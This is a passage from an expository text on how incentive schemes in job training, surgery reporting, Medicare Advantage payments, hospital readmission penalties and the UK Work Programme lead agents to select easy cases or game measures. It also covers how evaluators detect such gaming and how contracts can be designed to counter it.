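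The NHS's official measure of hospital deaths, introduced in 2011, does not adjust for palliative care. This removes the reason to overuse the palliative care code, but it makes a hospital that looks after many dying people appear worse than one that sends them to a hospice.

### Choosing when to report

From the 1980s, the American government paid local agencies to train poor and unemployed people under the Job Training Partnership Act. Agencies could win bonuses if enough of their trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the programme. The agency chose that day, which could be up to 90 days after the training ended.

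Suppose ten trainees finish a course on 1 March, and five have jobs. An agency that reports all ten immediately has an employment rate of 50%. Another agency, with the same course and the same trainees, first reports only the five who have jobs and keeps the others on its books. Over the next three months two of them find work, perhaps only briefly, and the agency reports each on their first day in the job. Its employment rate is 70%, because it has counted seven of the ten as employed.

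Agencies can also time their reports around the end of the year in June. An agency that has already earned its bonus can report its unemployed trainees that month, when they won't reduce the bonus, instead of carrying them into the new year. If an agency is just short of the target, it would rather wait until July to report them.

Courty and Marschke found that these agencies timed their reports to increase their bonuses, and that doing so used up resources that could have gone into training. The second finding matters because, without this loss, the timing would only have moved money from the government to the agencies.

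An auditor could detect this by measuring the time between each trainee's last class and the date of the report. If the agency takes trainees with jobs off its books within days but keeps those without jobs on until the 90-day limit or the last month of the year, it is probably choosing its dates. Some delays are justified because the agency is helping an unemployed trainee look for work, but its records should then show appointments, job applications and calls to employers during those weeks.

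The simplest remedy is for the government to set the date, for example by checking whether each trainee has a job exactly 90 days after the last class. The agency then can't pick a good day, but it can still ask a friendly employer to keep a trainee on until day 91. Checking wages again after a year would make that less worthwhile, though the agency would wait longer to be paid and the result would depend more on the local economy.

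## Risk adjustment and the selection it leaves

New York's heart surgeons, American transplant centres and Medicare Advantage insurers all worked under formulas that adjusted for how ill people were, and some of them still avoided hard cases. A formula can be accurate on average and still leave an agent with something to gain or fear from which cases it takes.

### Calculating a risk-adjusted rate

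*Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* calls the risk-adjusted mortality rate the most common way to allow for differences between hospitals' patients. A statistician first fits a model to the records of everyone who had a certain operation, to estimate how much each recorded trait, such as age or kidney failure, changes the odds of dying. Suppose a patient with no risk factors has a 1% chance of dying, or odds of 1 to 99. If kidney failure triples the odds and an emergency operation quadruples them, a patient with both has odds of 12 to 99, or a chance of about 10.8%.

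Adding up these chances across a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. *Cardiac Surgery by Surgeon*, an unofficial copy of New York's figures, lists a surgeon who did 121 bypass operations between 2009 and 2011 and lost two patients. The surgeon's death rate was 1.65% and the expected rate was 1.24%, or about 1.5 deaths, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.33. Multiplying that ratio by the statewide rate (about 1.56%, inferred from these figures) gives a risk-adjusted rate of 2.07%. The adjustment raised the surgeon's rate because the patients were healthier than average.

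Adjustment can remove most of the apparent differences between hospitals. In *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates*, 20 hospitals stood out as bad and three as good on the raw rates of patient falls. After adjustment, 18 of the 20 and all three good ones looked average. The study treats the adjusted result as correct, which is debatable, but most of these hospitals had stood out because of who their patients were.

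### What the agent can see

Suppose a surgeon could operate on 100 patients, and the model predicts a 10% risk of death for each. The surgeon notices that half of them are frail, which isn't in the records. The frail patients' true risk is 15%, and the others' is 5%. A surgeon who operates on all 100 expects ten deaths, as the model predicts.

| Patients the surgeon accepts | Deaths the model predicts | Deaths on average | Ratio |
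|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| The 50 who aren't frail | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| The 50 who are frail | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The surgeon halves the ratio by refusing the frail patients, without operating any better. An equally skilled colleague who accepts them looks three times as bad. Refusing patients lowers the ratio even if the surgeon sometimes misjudges who is frail. If the surgeon is right about 70% of the patients in each group, the 50 accepted patients include 15 frail ones, and the ratio is still only 0.8.

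*Predicting mortality in high-risk coronary artery bypass* (2012) notes that surgeons sometimes disagree with risk models, particularly about high-risk patients. The surgeons may be wrong in these cases. A surgeon who refuses a patient because they are too pessimistic gains nothing on average, but the patient still goes without the operation.

Selection can also distort the model. If nearly every surgeon refuses the frail patients, the recorded death rate for patients with these traits will be only about 5%. A statistician who refits the model will then predict about 5% for every patient with these traits, and a surgeon who still accepts everyone will have a ratio of actual to predicted deaths close to 2.

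Insurers can probably predict their members' spending better than the formula can. Medicare's 2004 formula explained 11% of the variation in people's spending the following year. According to reviews cited in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014), insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of that variation. Insurers have their members' past bills, which Medicare didn't collect at that time.

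### Chance in a small caseload

The New York surgeon's risk-adjusted rate was 2.07%, with a confidence interval from 0.23% to 7.48%. The true rate could plausibly have been far below the statewide rate or nearly five times as high, and the state found no difference when it compared the surgeon's rate with the statewide rate.

A surgeon has more to fear from a penalty that ignores this uncertainty. Suppose a hospital suspends anyone whose ratio is above 2. A surgeon of average skill with 1.5 expected deaths would lose their privileges after four deaths, and has a 6.6% chance of that many. With ten times as many similar patients, it would take 31 deaths, and the chance falls to about one in 5,000. (Medicare's transplant rule reduced such false alarms by also requiring a result that chance would seldom produce.)

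One more risky patient raises the surgeon's chance of suspension, while many can lower it, as at a transplant centre near its limit. If the surgeon with 1.5 expected deaths accepts one patient with an accurately predicted 10% risk of death, the chance of suspension rises from 6.6% to nearly 8%. Accepting ten such patients lowers it to about 4%, because expected deaths rise to 2.5 and it now takes six deaths to cross the limit. But patients arrive one at a time, so a surgeon who considers only the next patient has a reason to refuse.

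This arithmetic is consistent with the New York survey, in which 67% of surgeons admitted refusing a high-risk patient. Shahian and colleagues report that surgeons were more likely to refuse if they did fewer than 100 operations a year or had practised for less than ten years. Some of them may have been right to leave difficult operations to more experienced surgeons.

Rankings of whole hospitals are unstable too. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* compared hospitals' positions in two overlapping periods, using the same risk model. Between the periods, 70% of hospitals changed group when the researchers divided them into ten groups, and 34% did with three groups. These figures exaggerate the instability, because a hospital near a boundary can change group after a tiny change in its results. The study cites other research showing that adjusted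 results help predict a hospital's future performance, so they aren't just luck.

### Recorded traits and extreme cases

The surgeon, hospital or insurer under review often supplies the data for the adjustment. As earlier sections described, New York hospitals recorded more lung disease, and insurers add diagnoses. Such changes can hurt those who keep recording as before. Suppose the risk of death is 6% for patients with severe lung disease and 2% for those with mild lung disease, and most hospitals start recording both as "lung disease". If the two groups are equally large, the refitted model predicts 4% for anyone with the label. A hospital that still records only severe cases will then have 50% more deaths among them than the model predicts.

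Shahian et al. report that in the New York survey of cardiologists who do stenting, 88% of respondents thought colleagues were exaggerating patients' risk factors. These suspicions don't prove that doctors exaggerate, but a doctor who believes they do has less reason to trust an average rating.

Models can also fit badly for the sickest people. Brown and colleagues applied Medicare's 2004 formula to people's spending from before it took effect, when insurers couldn't yet have responded to it. The formula would have overpaid by an average of $893 a year for people with risk scores between the 75th and 99th percentiles, and underpaid by $5,907 for the top 1%. An insurer therefore had a reason to attract fairly sick people but still avoid the sickest.

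### Insurers' response to Medicare's 2004 formula

Before 2004, Medicare paid private insurers mainly according to a member's age, sex and similar characteristics, which explained only about 1% of the variation in spending. In 2004 it added about seventy medical conditions to the formula, which it expected to reduce the overpayments that arose because insurers' members were unusually healthy.

Brown and colleagues show how risk adjustment could fail in an example with three equally common kinds of people. The insurer can't refuse anyone, but it can spend money, for instance on advertising, to attract one kind. Finding the cancer patients who are cheaper to insure costs more than finding healthy people.

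| | Healthy | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment under the old formula | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit under the old formula | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment under the new formula | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit under the new formula | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the old formula, the insurer attracts healthy people, and Medicare pays 3 more than their care costs. The new formula pays the average cost for people with the same diagnosis, so the insurer switches to cancer patients in remission, whose care costs less than that average. Medicare's overpayment rises to 3.5, but the insurer's profit falls because these patients are harder to find.

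The result depends on how much costs vary among people with the same diagnosis. If the two kinds of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the overpayment falls to 2.5 and the new formula saves money. In Medicare's data, costs vary much more among people with high risk scores. An insurer that could avoid the costliest tenth of people with a score of 2, meaning twice the average expected cost, would make more than $5,000 on each of the rest. With a score of 5, it would make more than $9,000. Thomas Scully, a former head of the agency that runs Medicare, said in 2011 that risk adjustment had reversed insurers' incentives. He said they now looked for patients who brought in $50,000, because a payment of only $8,000 could never yield a profit of that size.

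Brown and colleagues tested the model with a 1994 to 2006 Medicare survey of about 11,000 people a year, linked to their medical bills. They compared people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed, before and after the change.

Before 2004, the people who moved had risk scores about 0.31 lower than those who stayed (the average score was about 1.1). Afterwards the gap narrowed by about 0.11, so insurers had begun to take sicker people, as Medicare intended. But for a given score, the cost of the people who moved fell by $1,218 a year relative to those who stayed. Their total spending remained as far below the stayers' as it had been under the old formula, even though Medicare was now paying more for them.

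The cancer category shows how this might happen. The formula paid the same for breast and prostate cancer, although breast cancer cost about $1,900 less a year to treat. After the change, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, while men didn't.

Medicare didn't have private members' bills, so Brown and colleagues used deaths to estimate the effect on overpayments across all private members, because people cost far more in the year they die. Under the new formula, private members' death rates were further below what their scores implied than under the old one. Brown and colleagues converted this into an extra overpayment of $317 a year per member. Medicare also raised its payments to private plans generally in these years, which brought the total increase to between $736 and $988.

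These estimates are uncertain. Only 464 of the roughly 1,500 moves into private plans came after the change, and the data behind the $1,218 estimate are compatible with a true value anywhere from about $30 to $2,400. Brown and colleagues also gave different totals for overpayments in 2006, $30 billion in a 2011 working paper and $23 billion in another draft from that year. In both drafts they concluded that overpayments had risen. In the published abstract they claim only that there is no evidence of a net fall, which the data support better.

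Later studies disagreed about whether insurers kept selecting this way. Brown and colleagues report that MedPAC, using records for everyone in Medicare, found nearly the same amount of selection in 2007 and 2008. A 2012 study by McWilliams, Hsu and Newhouse found that selection had decreased by then. The insurers' incentives had changed, because Medicare was paying private plans 13% to 14% more than traditional Medicare would have spent on an average person. In the three-group example, a 20% rise in every payment makes it more profitable to accept everybody than to search for patients in remission.

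A newer objection is that MedPAC may overestimate favourable selection because it assumes that members it can't measure resemble those it can, who switched from traditional Medicare. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026) used insurers' own records of members' care from 2020 to 2022 and found less favourable selection than MedPAC had. Members who hadn't switched were more often under 75, and younger members cost more relative to their risk scores. However, the researchers acknowledge that some of the age difference may come from how insurers control care and record diagnoses.

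This objection applies less strongly to Brown's result, because it would explain the change in 2004 only if the difference between switchers and other members had also changed then. Brown's analysis of deaths also covered all private members, including those who had never switched.

### High-risk patients and surgeons' ratings

Surgeons often complain that hard cases damage their ratings, which can be checked with data from New York. Hannan, Siu and Kumar (1997, *Medical Care*) examined bypass surgery by 87 surgeons at 31 hospitals there between 1990 and 1992. They defined high-risk patients as those with a predicted death rate of at least 7.5%. The risk-adjusted death rate was 2.94% for these patients and 3.02% for the others, so the adjustment slightly overcorrected for high risk.

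They also calculated each surgeon's rate with and without the high-risk patients. Including these patients left 41 of the 87 surgeons with a rate at least as good as without them, and gave the other 46 a worse one. We would expect about that split from chance alone. None of the hospitals' differences was statistically significant. Hannan had helped to develop New York's reporting system, so he had an interest in defending it, but critics could check these simple comparisons.

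The worry persisted outside New York, and Englum, Saha-Chaudhuri and colleagues (2015) examined how a national risk model performed for high-risk patients, using 494,955 bypass operations at 1,002 hospitals from 2008 to 2010. The riskiest 1% of patients would number almost 5,000, enough to show a fairly small error in the model's predictions for them.

Studies like this cover only patients whom a surgeon accepted. If surgeons had already refused people who looked sicker than their records, the remaining high-risk patients would have better outcomes than the model predicted, and the model would seem to adjust enough for risk, or even too much. The New York result is therefore good evidence that surgeons weren't penalized for the high-risk patients they took, but weaker evidence about the patients they refused.

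Better surgeons may also have taken harder cases. Shahian and colleagues describe a study of New York operations from 1997 to 1999 in which a patient whose predicted risk was 10 percentage points higher had a surgeon whose observed-to-expected ratio was 0.034 lower, on average. Both this difference and the gap between 2.94% and 3.02% are small. A surgeon of average skill might do slightly worse with high-risk patients than the overall figures suggest.

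A fair risk model helps surgeons only if they believe it is fair. In the survey of New York cardiologists, 85% of respondents felt that risk models gave them too little protection when they did high-risk procedures. In a Pennsylvania survey, 79% of the cardiologists and surgeons who responded were concerned that the adjustment was inadequate. Colleagues also remember a single death more easily than a slightly higher expected death rate, and a surgeon with a short record has few other results to show them. In 1913 the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman argued that stomach-cancer operations could be worthwhile even if half the patients died, but that only a surgeon with a secure reputation could risk doing them.

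*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) still lists avoidance of high-risk patients among the possible effects of publishing results, and recommends better risk adjustment and expert interpretation of the figures. An expert could explain that two deaths among 121 patients mean very little, but that might not reassure a surgeon whose hospital suspends surgeons automatically.

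### Richer adjustment in 2025 and 2026

A standard observed-to-expected ratio combines all of a hospital's patients, so good results with easy patients can hide bad results with hard ones. *Harnessing the power of virtual (digital) twins* (2025) compares hospitals' results for patients with similar recorded traits, whom it calls virtual twins. The researchers identified two hospitals with especially good results in heart surgery. They then compared the hospitals' estimated risks for a difficult group of patients, those who were having an aortic valve replaced and needed more than one planned procedure.

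This could help a cardiologist decide where to send a difficult patient. But the researchers could compare only patients who had a close match. If a hospital refuses every patient of a certain kind, it has no results for that kind to compare. Two patients whose records match may also differ in ways that only the surgeon noticed, as in the example of the 100 patients.

Machine learning has the same limit. A flexible model might capture how much more dangerous kidney failure is after 80, which a simpler model could miss, but it can't adjust for frailty if nobody records it. Adding a frailty score would help, since a surgeon could no longer halve the ratio by refusing frail patients. But a surgeon who assigns the score can exaggerate it. A test that another department performs, such as a timed walk, would be harder to manipulate.

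Independent records can also help detect exaggerated diagnoses. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) ranks insurers' contracts by how intensively they record illness, using 128,455 people who moved from traditional Medicare to private plans in 2019. The new insurer didn't control the doctors who made these people's earlier diagnoses, so those diagnoses provide a baseline. But the median contract had only 49 of these people, so chance could move a small insurer far up or down the ranking.

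Better prediction doesn't necessarily reduce selection. In the cancer example, the new formula predicted costs more accurately than the old one, yet the overpayment rose. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that Medicare should judge a formula by its incentives as well as its accuracy. A later section covers formulas designed on that principle.

They also warn that updating a formula with newer data can make it worse. Medicare sets the payment for each condition from the costs of people in traditional Medicare. If the people with diabetes whose care costs least move to private plans, those who stay behind cost more on average. The next update then raises the payment for diabetes, which gives private insurers even more reason to attract the low-cost patients. Brown and colleagues suggest that Medicare could instead cut the payment for a condition when unusually large numbers of people who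 have it start moving to private plans.

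## Telling real improvement from an easier mix of cases

Suppose an employment service starts to earn a bonus for each client who finds a job, and a year later its success rate has risen from 55% to 70%. The service may have improved, or it may be serving people who were always more likely to find work. To tell which, an evaluator can sort the clients into groups by difficulty and split the change in the overall rate into two parts:

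change in overall rate = Σ s̄ × Δr + Σ r̄ × Δs

Here r is a group's success rate and s is its share of the clients. Δ means the change from before to after, the bar means the average of before and after, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The first sum is the improvement within groups, and the second is the effect of the change in the mix of clients.

| | Share of clients before | Share after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
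|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clients | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Hard clients | 50% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| All clients | 100% | 100% | 55% | 70% |

Neither group's success rate changed, so the first sum is zero. The second is 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.15, which is the whole 15-point rise.

The split between real improvement and an easier mix can be wrong when cases within a group differ in difficulty. Suppose half the hard clients have a 50% chance of finding work and the other half have a 10% chance. If the service drops the second half, the success rate of its hard clients rises from 30% to 50%, and the formula wrongly counts this as improvement.

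Relabelling clients can also make the formula show an improvement that didn't happen. Suppose the service has 50 easy clients, of whom 40 find work, and 50 hard clients, of whom 15 do. It then relabels ten of the easy clients as hard, including five who found work. The success rate rises from 80% to 87.5% among easy clients and from 30% to 33.3% among hard ones, although nobody's result has changed. The formula shows a 5.2-point gain from better performance, cancelled by an equal loss from a shift towards harder clients.

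### Tests, from strongest to weakest

A lottery is the strongest test, because providers can't influence the draw. A government could draw lots to decide which towns' employment services receive the bonus, then compare all the jobseekers in the two sets of towns, including those the services turned away. Dividing clients between two providers by lot is less informative, because it shows which provider does better but not whether the bonus improved either of them. Even with a good lottery, comparing averages can miss skimping on the hardest clients, because their results may worsen while the average rises.

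Without a lottery, the evaluator can still follow everyone who was eligible, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart-attack patients. Suppose the service in the table has 100 places in a town with 100 easy and 100 hard jobseekers. Without help, 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones would find work. Before the bonus, 55 of the people served and 40 of the others found jobs, a total of 95. After the bonus, 70 of the people served and 22 of the others did, a total of 92. The service's success rate rose by 15 percentage points, but three fewer people found jobs. This test can miss a small effect if the service reaches only a few of those eligible, and it fails if the provider controls who counts as eligible, as a school does when it takes pupils off its register.

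A stronger local economy would also change the total, so the evaluator should compare the town with similar towns that have no bonus. That comparison assumes the towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. It understates the effect if services in the other towns copy the new methods.

Another test is to look for the missing hard cases elsewhere, as researchers did when they counted New York heart patients in Cleveland. This test misses people whom nobody served, and it needs records from outside the programme. *Impact of pay-for-performance on hospital readmissions in Lebanon* (2024) couldn't rule out that hospitals had treated some returning patients in emergency rooms to avoid readmitting them. The health ministry doesn't cover emergency care for its beneficiaries, so it had no data on those visits.

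Checking an unrewarded measure is the weakest way to detect selection of easy cases, because a provider that picks them will usually do better on that measure too. It is more useful for detecting work aimed narrowly at the rewarded measure. Under its 1996 school reforms, for example, Chicago put 71 elementary schools on probation in 1996–97. Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* reports that scores on the test the city used to judge schools rose substantially, but warns that a changing population could have affected them, for instance if middle-class pupils returned to the city's schools.

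Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that Chicago's scores on the rewarded test had risen sharply compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils made no such gain on a low-stakes state exam. If stronger pupils had joined the schools, scores on both tests should have risen. The difference suggests that pupils had learned skills specific to the rewarded test or were trying harder on it. The state exam could still have missed some real learning, since it didn't cover exactly the same material.

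### The fall in American hospital readmissions

When a patient returns to hospital soon after going home, the hospital may have discharged them too early or failed to arrange follow-up care. In March 2010 the Affordable Care Act created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, under which Medicare penalises hospitals that have more readmissions within 30 days than expected given their patients' risks. Penalties began in October 2012 for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty was 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments at first and 3% from 2015.

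Readmissions fell after the law passed, mostly before any hospital had paid a penalty, and many people called the programme a success. The programme was not randomised, so researchers had to compare the three conditions with other conditions, and the penalised hospitals with exempt ones.

Part of the fall came from a change in how hospitals billed Medicare. Until 2011, a hospital could list only nine or ten diagnoses on each claim, but a new electronic format then allowed 25. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) reports that 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010, and that 70% listed eleven or more two months later. Medicare's risk model used diagnoses from the previous year's claims, so patients began to look sicker.

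As with New York's bypass reports, fuller records raised the number of bad outcomes that the model predicted, which lowered the adjusted rate even if just as many patients came back. In this case, the records were probably fuller because of the new format rather than gaming.

When Ody and colleagues counted all the diagnoses on each claim, they found that the readmission rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster in the thirty months between the law's passage and the first penalties than it had before. When they counted only the first nine diagnoses, the rate fell 0.54 points a year faster, or about an extra 1.35 points over the thirty months.

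Even that smaller fall wasn't clearly due to the programme. The rate for the three targeted conditions fell 0.22 points a year more than the rate for other conditions, but it had started higher. If better care prevents a tenth of readmissions, a rate of 20% falls by two points and a rate of 10% by one. Ody and colleagues found that the percentage falls, relative to the starting rates, did not differ significantly between the targeted conditions and the others, or between penalised and exempt hospitals. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

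### Patients who stayed in hospital without being admitted

A hospital can also keep a patient "under observation" and bill Medicare for outpatient care, though the patient is often on the same ward and has the same doctors as admitted patients. If a heart-failure patient comes back ten days after discharge and spends a night under observation, the programme doesn't count a readmission. It also doesn't count a return to hospital by a patient whose first stay was for observation.

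*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) compared readmission rates before the law with rates after the penalties began. It covered 8.9 million hospital stays and used only the first nine diagnoses from each, to avoid the paperwork problem.

| Change in readmission rate, in percentage points | Targeted conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
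|---|---|---|---|
| Counting only admitted patients | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Counting observation stays too | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

When observation stays were included, more than half of the fall in readmissions disappeared, and the remaining difference between targeted and other conditions was small enough to be due to chance. This result depends on counting observation stays both as first stays and as returns. When the researchers counted them only as returns, readmissions still fell about 0.3 points more for the targeted conditions. Readmission rates for these conditions also fell about half a point more at exempt hospitals than at penalised ones, which is further evidence against a large effect. But the exempt hospitals include small rural and federal hospitals, where rates may have changed for other reasons.

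Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, found that observation stays grew at nearly the same rate for conditions targeted by the readmission penalties as for other conditions. The growth therefore doesn't show that hospitals used observation to escape the penalties. They think a more likely cause was Medicare's auditors, who were refusing to pay for short admissions. The auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, while the readmission penalties came to $521 million in 2022.

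Wright and colleagues also argue that relabelling patients would have lost hospitals money, because it can cut the payment for a stay by more than 75%. This is less convincing for a single patient at a hospital already above the limit, where avoiding one recorded readmission could save more than the hospital loses on the bill. MedPAC (2018) explains that when the national readmission rate is 20%, the penalty formula charges a hospital five times the cost of its excess readmissions. The better evidence against relabelling is that, after penalties began, observation grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the targeted conditions than for others, a small but statistically significant difference. Wright and colleagues also found no significant difference between penalised and unpenalised hospitals. However, an earlier study they cite found that some hospitals used more observation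 for heart-failure patients just before day 30 than just after it, a possible sign of relabelling.

Whatever the hospitals intended, a growing number of patients were no longer counted. Overall hospital admissions also fell by 13% between 2009 and 2014, according to an analysis that Lagasse describes in *ACA-linked readmission rate improvements misleading*. If people become less likely to enter hospital in any given month, they are also less likely to do so in the month after a discharge. If readmissions fell by the same proportion, a readmission rate of 22% would drop to about 19%, a larger decrease than the one observed. The real effect was probably smaller, because the patients hospitals still admitted would tend to be sicker.

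### Bad luck and the response to penalties

A hospital with 100 patients and a true readmission rate of 20% will record a rate of 25% or more about one year in eight. The next year its rate will, on average, return to 20% without any change in care. This regression to the mean has little effect on a national average, because lucky hospitals balance unlucky ones, but it can make penalties seem to work if researchers look at how hospitals with bad results change afterwards. Healthcare Dive reported an early study in which readmissions fell most at the worst-performing hospitals, a pattern that luck alone would produce.

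*Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* estimated that luck, in the form of regression to the mean, could explain between 35% and 48% of the improvement among hospitals with an incentive to improve between 2016 and 2019, depending on the condition. That leaves more than half of the improvement to other causes.

*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) makes the best case for the programme. Gupta compared hospitals that had stronger and weaker reasons to respond under the penalty rules. He found that hospitals' responses explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and attributed about half to better care. According to an earlier version of the paper, the other mechanism he examined was a change in which patients hospitals admitted. His method can detect a hospital-wide improvement that a comparison between conditions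 would miss, but such an improvement wouldn't explain why readmissions also fell at exempt hospitals.

Other comparisons between hospitals were less encouraging. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients didn't improve more than others, even though they had more money at stake. Gupta, David and Kim, in *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, found that a large home-care company gave more care to heart patients from hospitals at greater risk of penalties. This is good evidence that the penalties changed what people did, but the extra care didn't seem to reduce readmissions.

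The national rate later stopped falling. *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions* (2025) cites federal figures showing 13.9 readmissions per 100 admissions from 2016 to 2020, with no clear trend. These figures cover all causes, so a small change in the rate for the targeted conditions might not show.

### The dispute over deaths

If hospitals were refusing to readmit people who needed care, we would expect more patients to die after going home. Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, using about 8 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. They found that deaths within 30 days of discharge increased for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the increase after the programme was announced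 was 0.22 percentage points, or about two more deaths per thousand patients.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) used similar data and found no evidence of harm. Deaths after discharge were already rising for heart failure and pneumonia before the program was announced, and the trend didn't change significantly at the announcement or when penalties began. For heart failure, the rise had started as early as 2007.

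For heart failure, the two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that the death rate rose by 0.004 percentage points a month before the announcement and 0.010 points a month afterwards. Over thirty months, the difference adds up to 0.18 points, about the size of the increase that worried Wadhera and colleagues. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an increase of 0.45 points. For pneumonia, the studies conflict, because Khera and colleagues found that the rise paused after the announcement.

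*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* (2019) compared deaths in the penalty period with a projection of the earlier trend. The heart-failure death rate was 0.67 percentage points above the projection among white patients and 0.30 points above it among black patients, though the difference among black patients could be due to chance. Pneumonia deaths were close to the projection for both groups. Gupta found that the penalties had reduced deaths from heart attacks. There is little evidence of harm to heart-attack patients and conflicting evidence for pneumonia, but a small increase in heart-failure deaths remains plausible.

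Like the readmission rates, these death rates cover only people admitted to hospital. Khera and colleagues found that patients admitted with heart failure were increasingly sick on average between 2006 and 2014, as admissions fell. If hospitals were treating milder cases without admitting them, the death rate among admitted patients could rise even if no patient was worse off. Risk adjustment removes only the part of this change that appears in the records. A stronger study would follow everyone on Medicare with heart failure, whether or not they were admitted, and count all deaths.

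## Contracts that make hard cases worth taking

Once an evaluator has shown that a service avoids hard cases, the principal still needs a contract that prevents this. The most direct remedy is to pay more for those cases.

In the earlier model's example, an easy client had a 90% chance of earning the agent a bonus of 10 for work that cost 1, so the client was worth 8. A hard client had a 40% chance of earning the agent a bonus, for work that cost 2. If the agent has a queue of easy clients, the agent will prefer a hard client only if the bonus for that client exceeds 25. Cutting the easy bonus as well is cheaper. With an easy bonus of 6, an easy client is worth 4.4, less than the 5 the agent could earn elsewhere, so a bonus of 18 for a hard client is enough.

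### Higher prices in the Work Programme

From June 2011, the British government paid contractors to find jobs for long-term unemployed people, and offered more for those it expected to be harder to place. According to the National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014), the government sorted people into nine payment groups by age, benefit and other characteristics. Excluding a small joining fee, a contractor could earn up to £3,410 for a jobseeker under 25 and up to £13,120 for someone who had moved from an older sickness benefit.

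Contractors still spent little on the harder groups. By 2014 they planned to spend an average of £630 on each person in these groups, 54% less than the £1,360 they had planned when they bid for the work, according to UK Parliament's *Work programme Chairs statement*. The National Audit Office's figures suggest why. The last column of the table multiplies the maximum payment by the share of people who found lasting work. Contractors actually earned less than this, because not everyone stayed in work long enough to earn them the maximum.

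| Group | Maximum payment | Found lasting work | Maximum income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers aged 18 to 24 | £3,410 | 32% | £1,091 |
| Jobseekers aged 25 and over | £3,995 | 27% | £1,079 |
| New claimants of the main sickness benefit | £5,900 | 11% | £649 |

Contractors earned almost 50% more for placing a sick claimant in work than for placing a jobseeker over 25, but so few sick claimants found work that contractors earned about 40% less per claimant on average. The payment for each job would have had to be about £9,800 to make up the difference. The government had initially expected 22% of sick claimants to find lasting work. At that rate, each claimant would have brought in up to £1,298, close to the £1,360 that contractors planned to spend per person in their bids. The actual rate was half as high, and planned spending also fell by about half. Contractors therefore seem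 to have spent roughly what each group earned them, although their cuts may be one reason why so few sick people found jobs.

Better average prices wouldn't have removed the differences within each group. In *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, Carter and Whitworth (2015) used a household survey to follow 528 unemployed people similar to those in four of the payment groups, and ranked them by their predicted chance of finding lasting work. About 37% of the top tenth found it, compared with less than 2% of the bottom tenth. A person's payment group alone was almost useless for predicting this. A contractor could expect up to £1,480 from a jobseeker over 25 with the higher chance, and up to £80 from one with the lower chance.

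In *Support for All in the UK Work Programme* (Rees, Whitworth and Carter, 2014), a subcontractor described how providers graded clients on their first day. Green clients came in once or twice a week and amber ones at least once a fortnight, but for a red client "it could be a phone call once a month". Giving some clients so little attention is called parking, a form of skimping. Another provider said that some clients only looked neglected, because they were waiting for drug or alcohol treatment to work. Rees and colleagues also found that disabled people were less likely than others to find lasting work under each of the 40 contracts. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove neglect, since disabled people face extra barriers to work.

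The government's own evaluators, Foster, Metcalf and colleagues, also found in *Work Programme evaluation* that the prices had "little impact" on whom providers prioritised. Providers said that people within a payment group needed very different amounts of help, and that helping those with the greatest needs sometimes cost more than the payment. Services for sick claimants seem to have developed partly because officials began to supervise contractors more closely. Earlier programmes had found work for about 12% of comparable people, so the gap probably existed before the Work Programme, which failed to close it.

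Carter and Whitworth suggest basing prices on each person's predicted chance of finding work, for instance in three bands. Australia has used a similar system since 2009 but has had to revise it repeatedly, partly because providers gamed it. Carter and Whitworth's model may predict less well for new clients, because they tested it on the same people they used to build it.

They also describe a price that rises as the contractor places more clients in jobs. A contractor with 100 clients might get £1,000 for each of the first 20 jobs and £3,000 for each one after that. The government doesn't need to know which clients are hard to place. But a contractor who doesn't expect to get past 20 has no more reason to help the harder clients than under a flat price.

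### Overpaying for signs of illness

In 2000 the health economists Jacob Glazer and Thomas McGuire showed that a payer can also sometimes do better by paying insurers more than the average cost of people with a sign of illness, such as a diagnosis, and less than the average cost of people without it.

Suppose a sick member costs $10,000 a year and a healthy member $2,000. Half of all members have a certain diagnosis on their records. Of those with the diagnosis, 90% are sick, compared with 10% of the rest.

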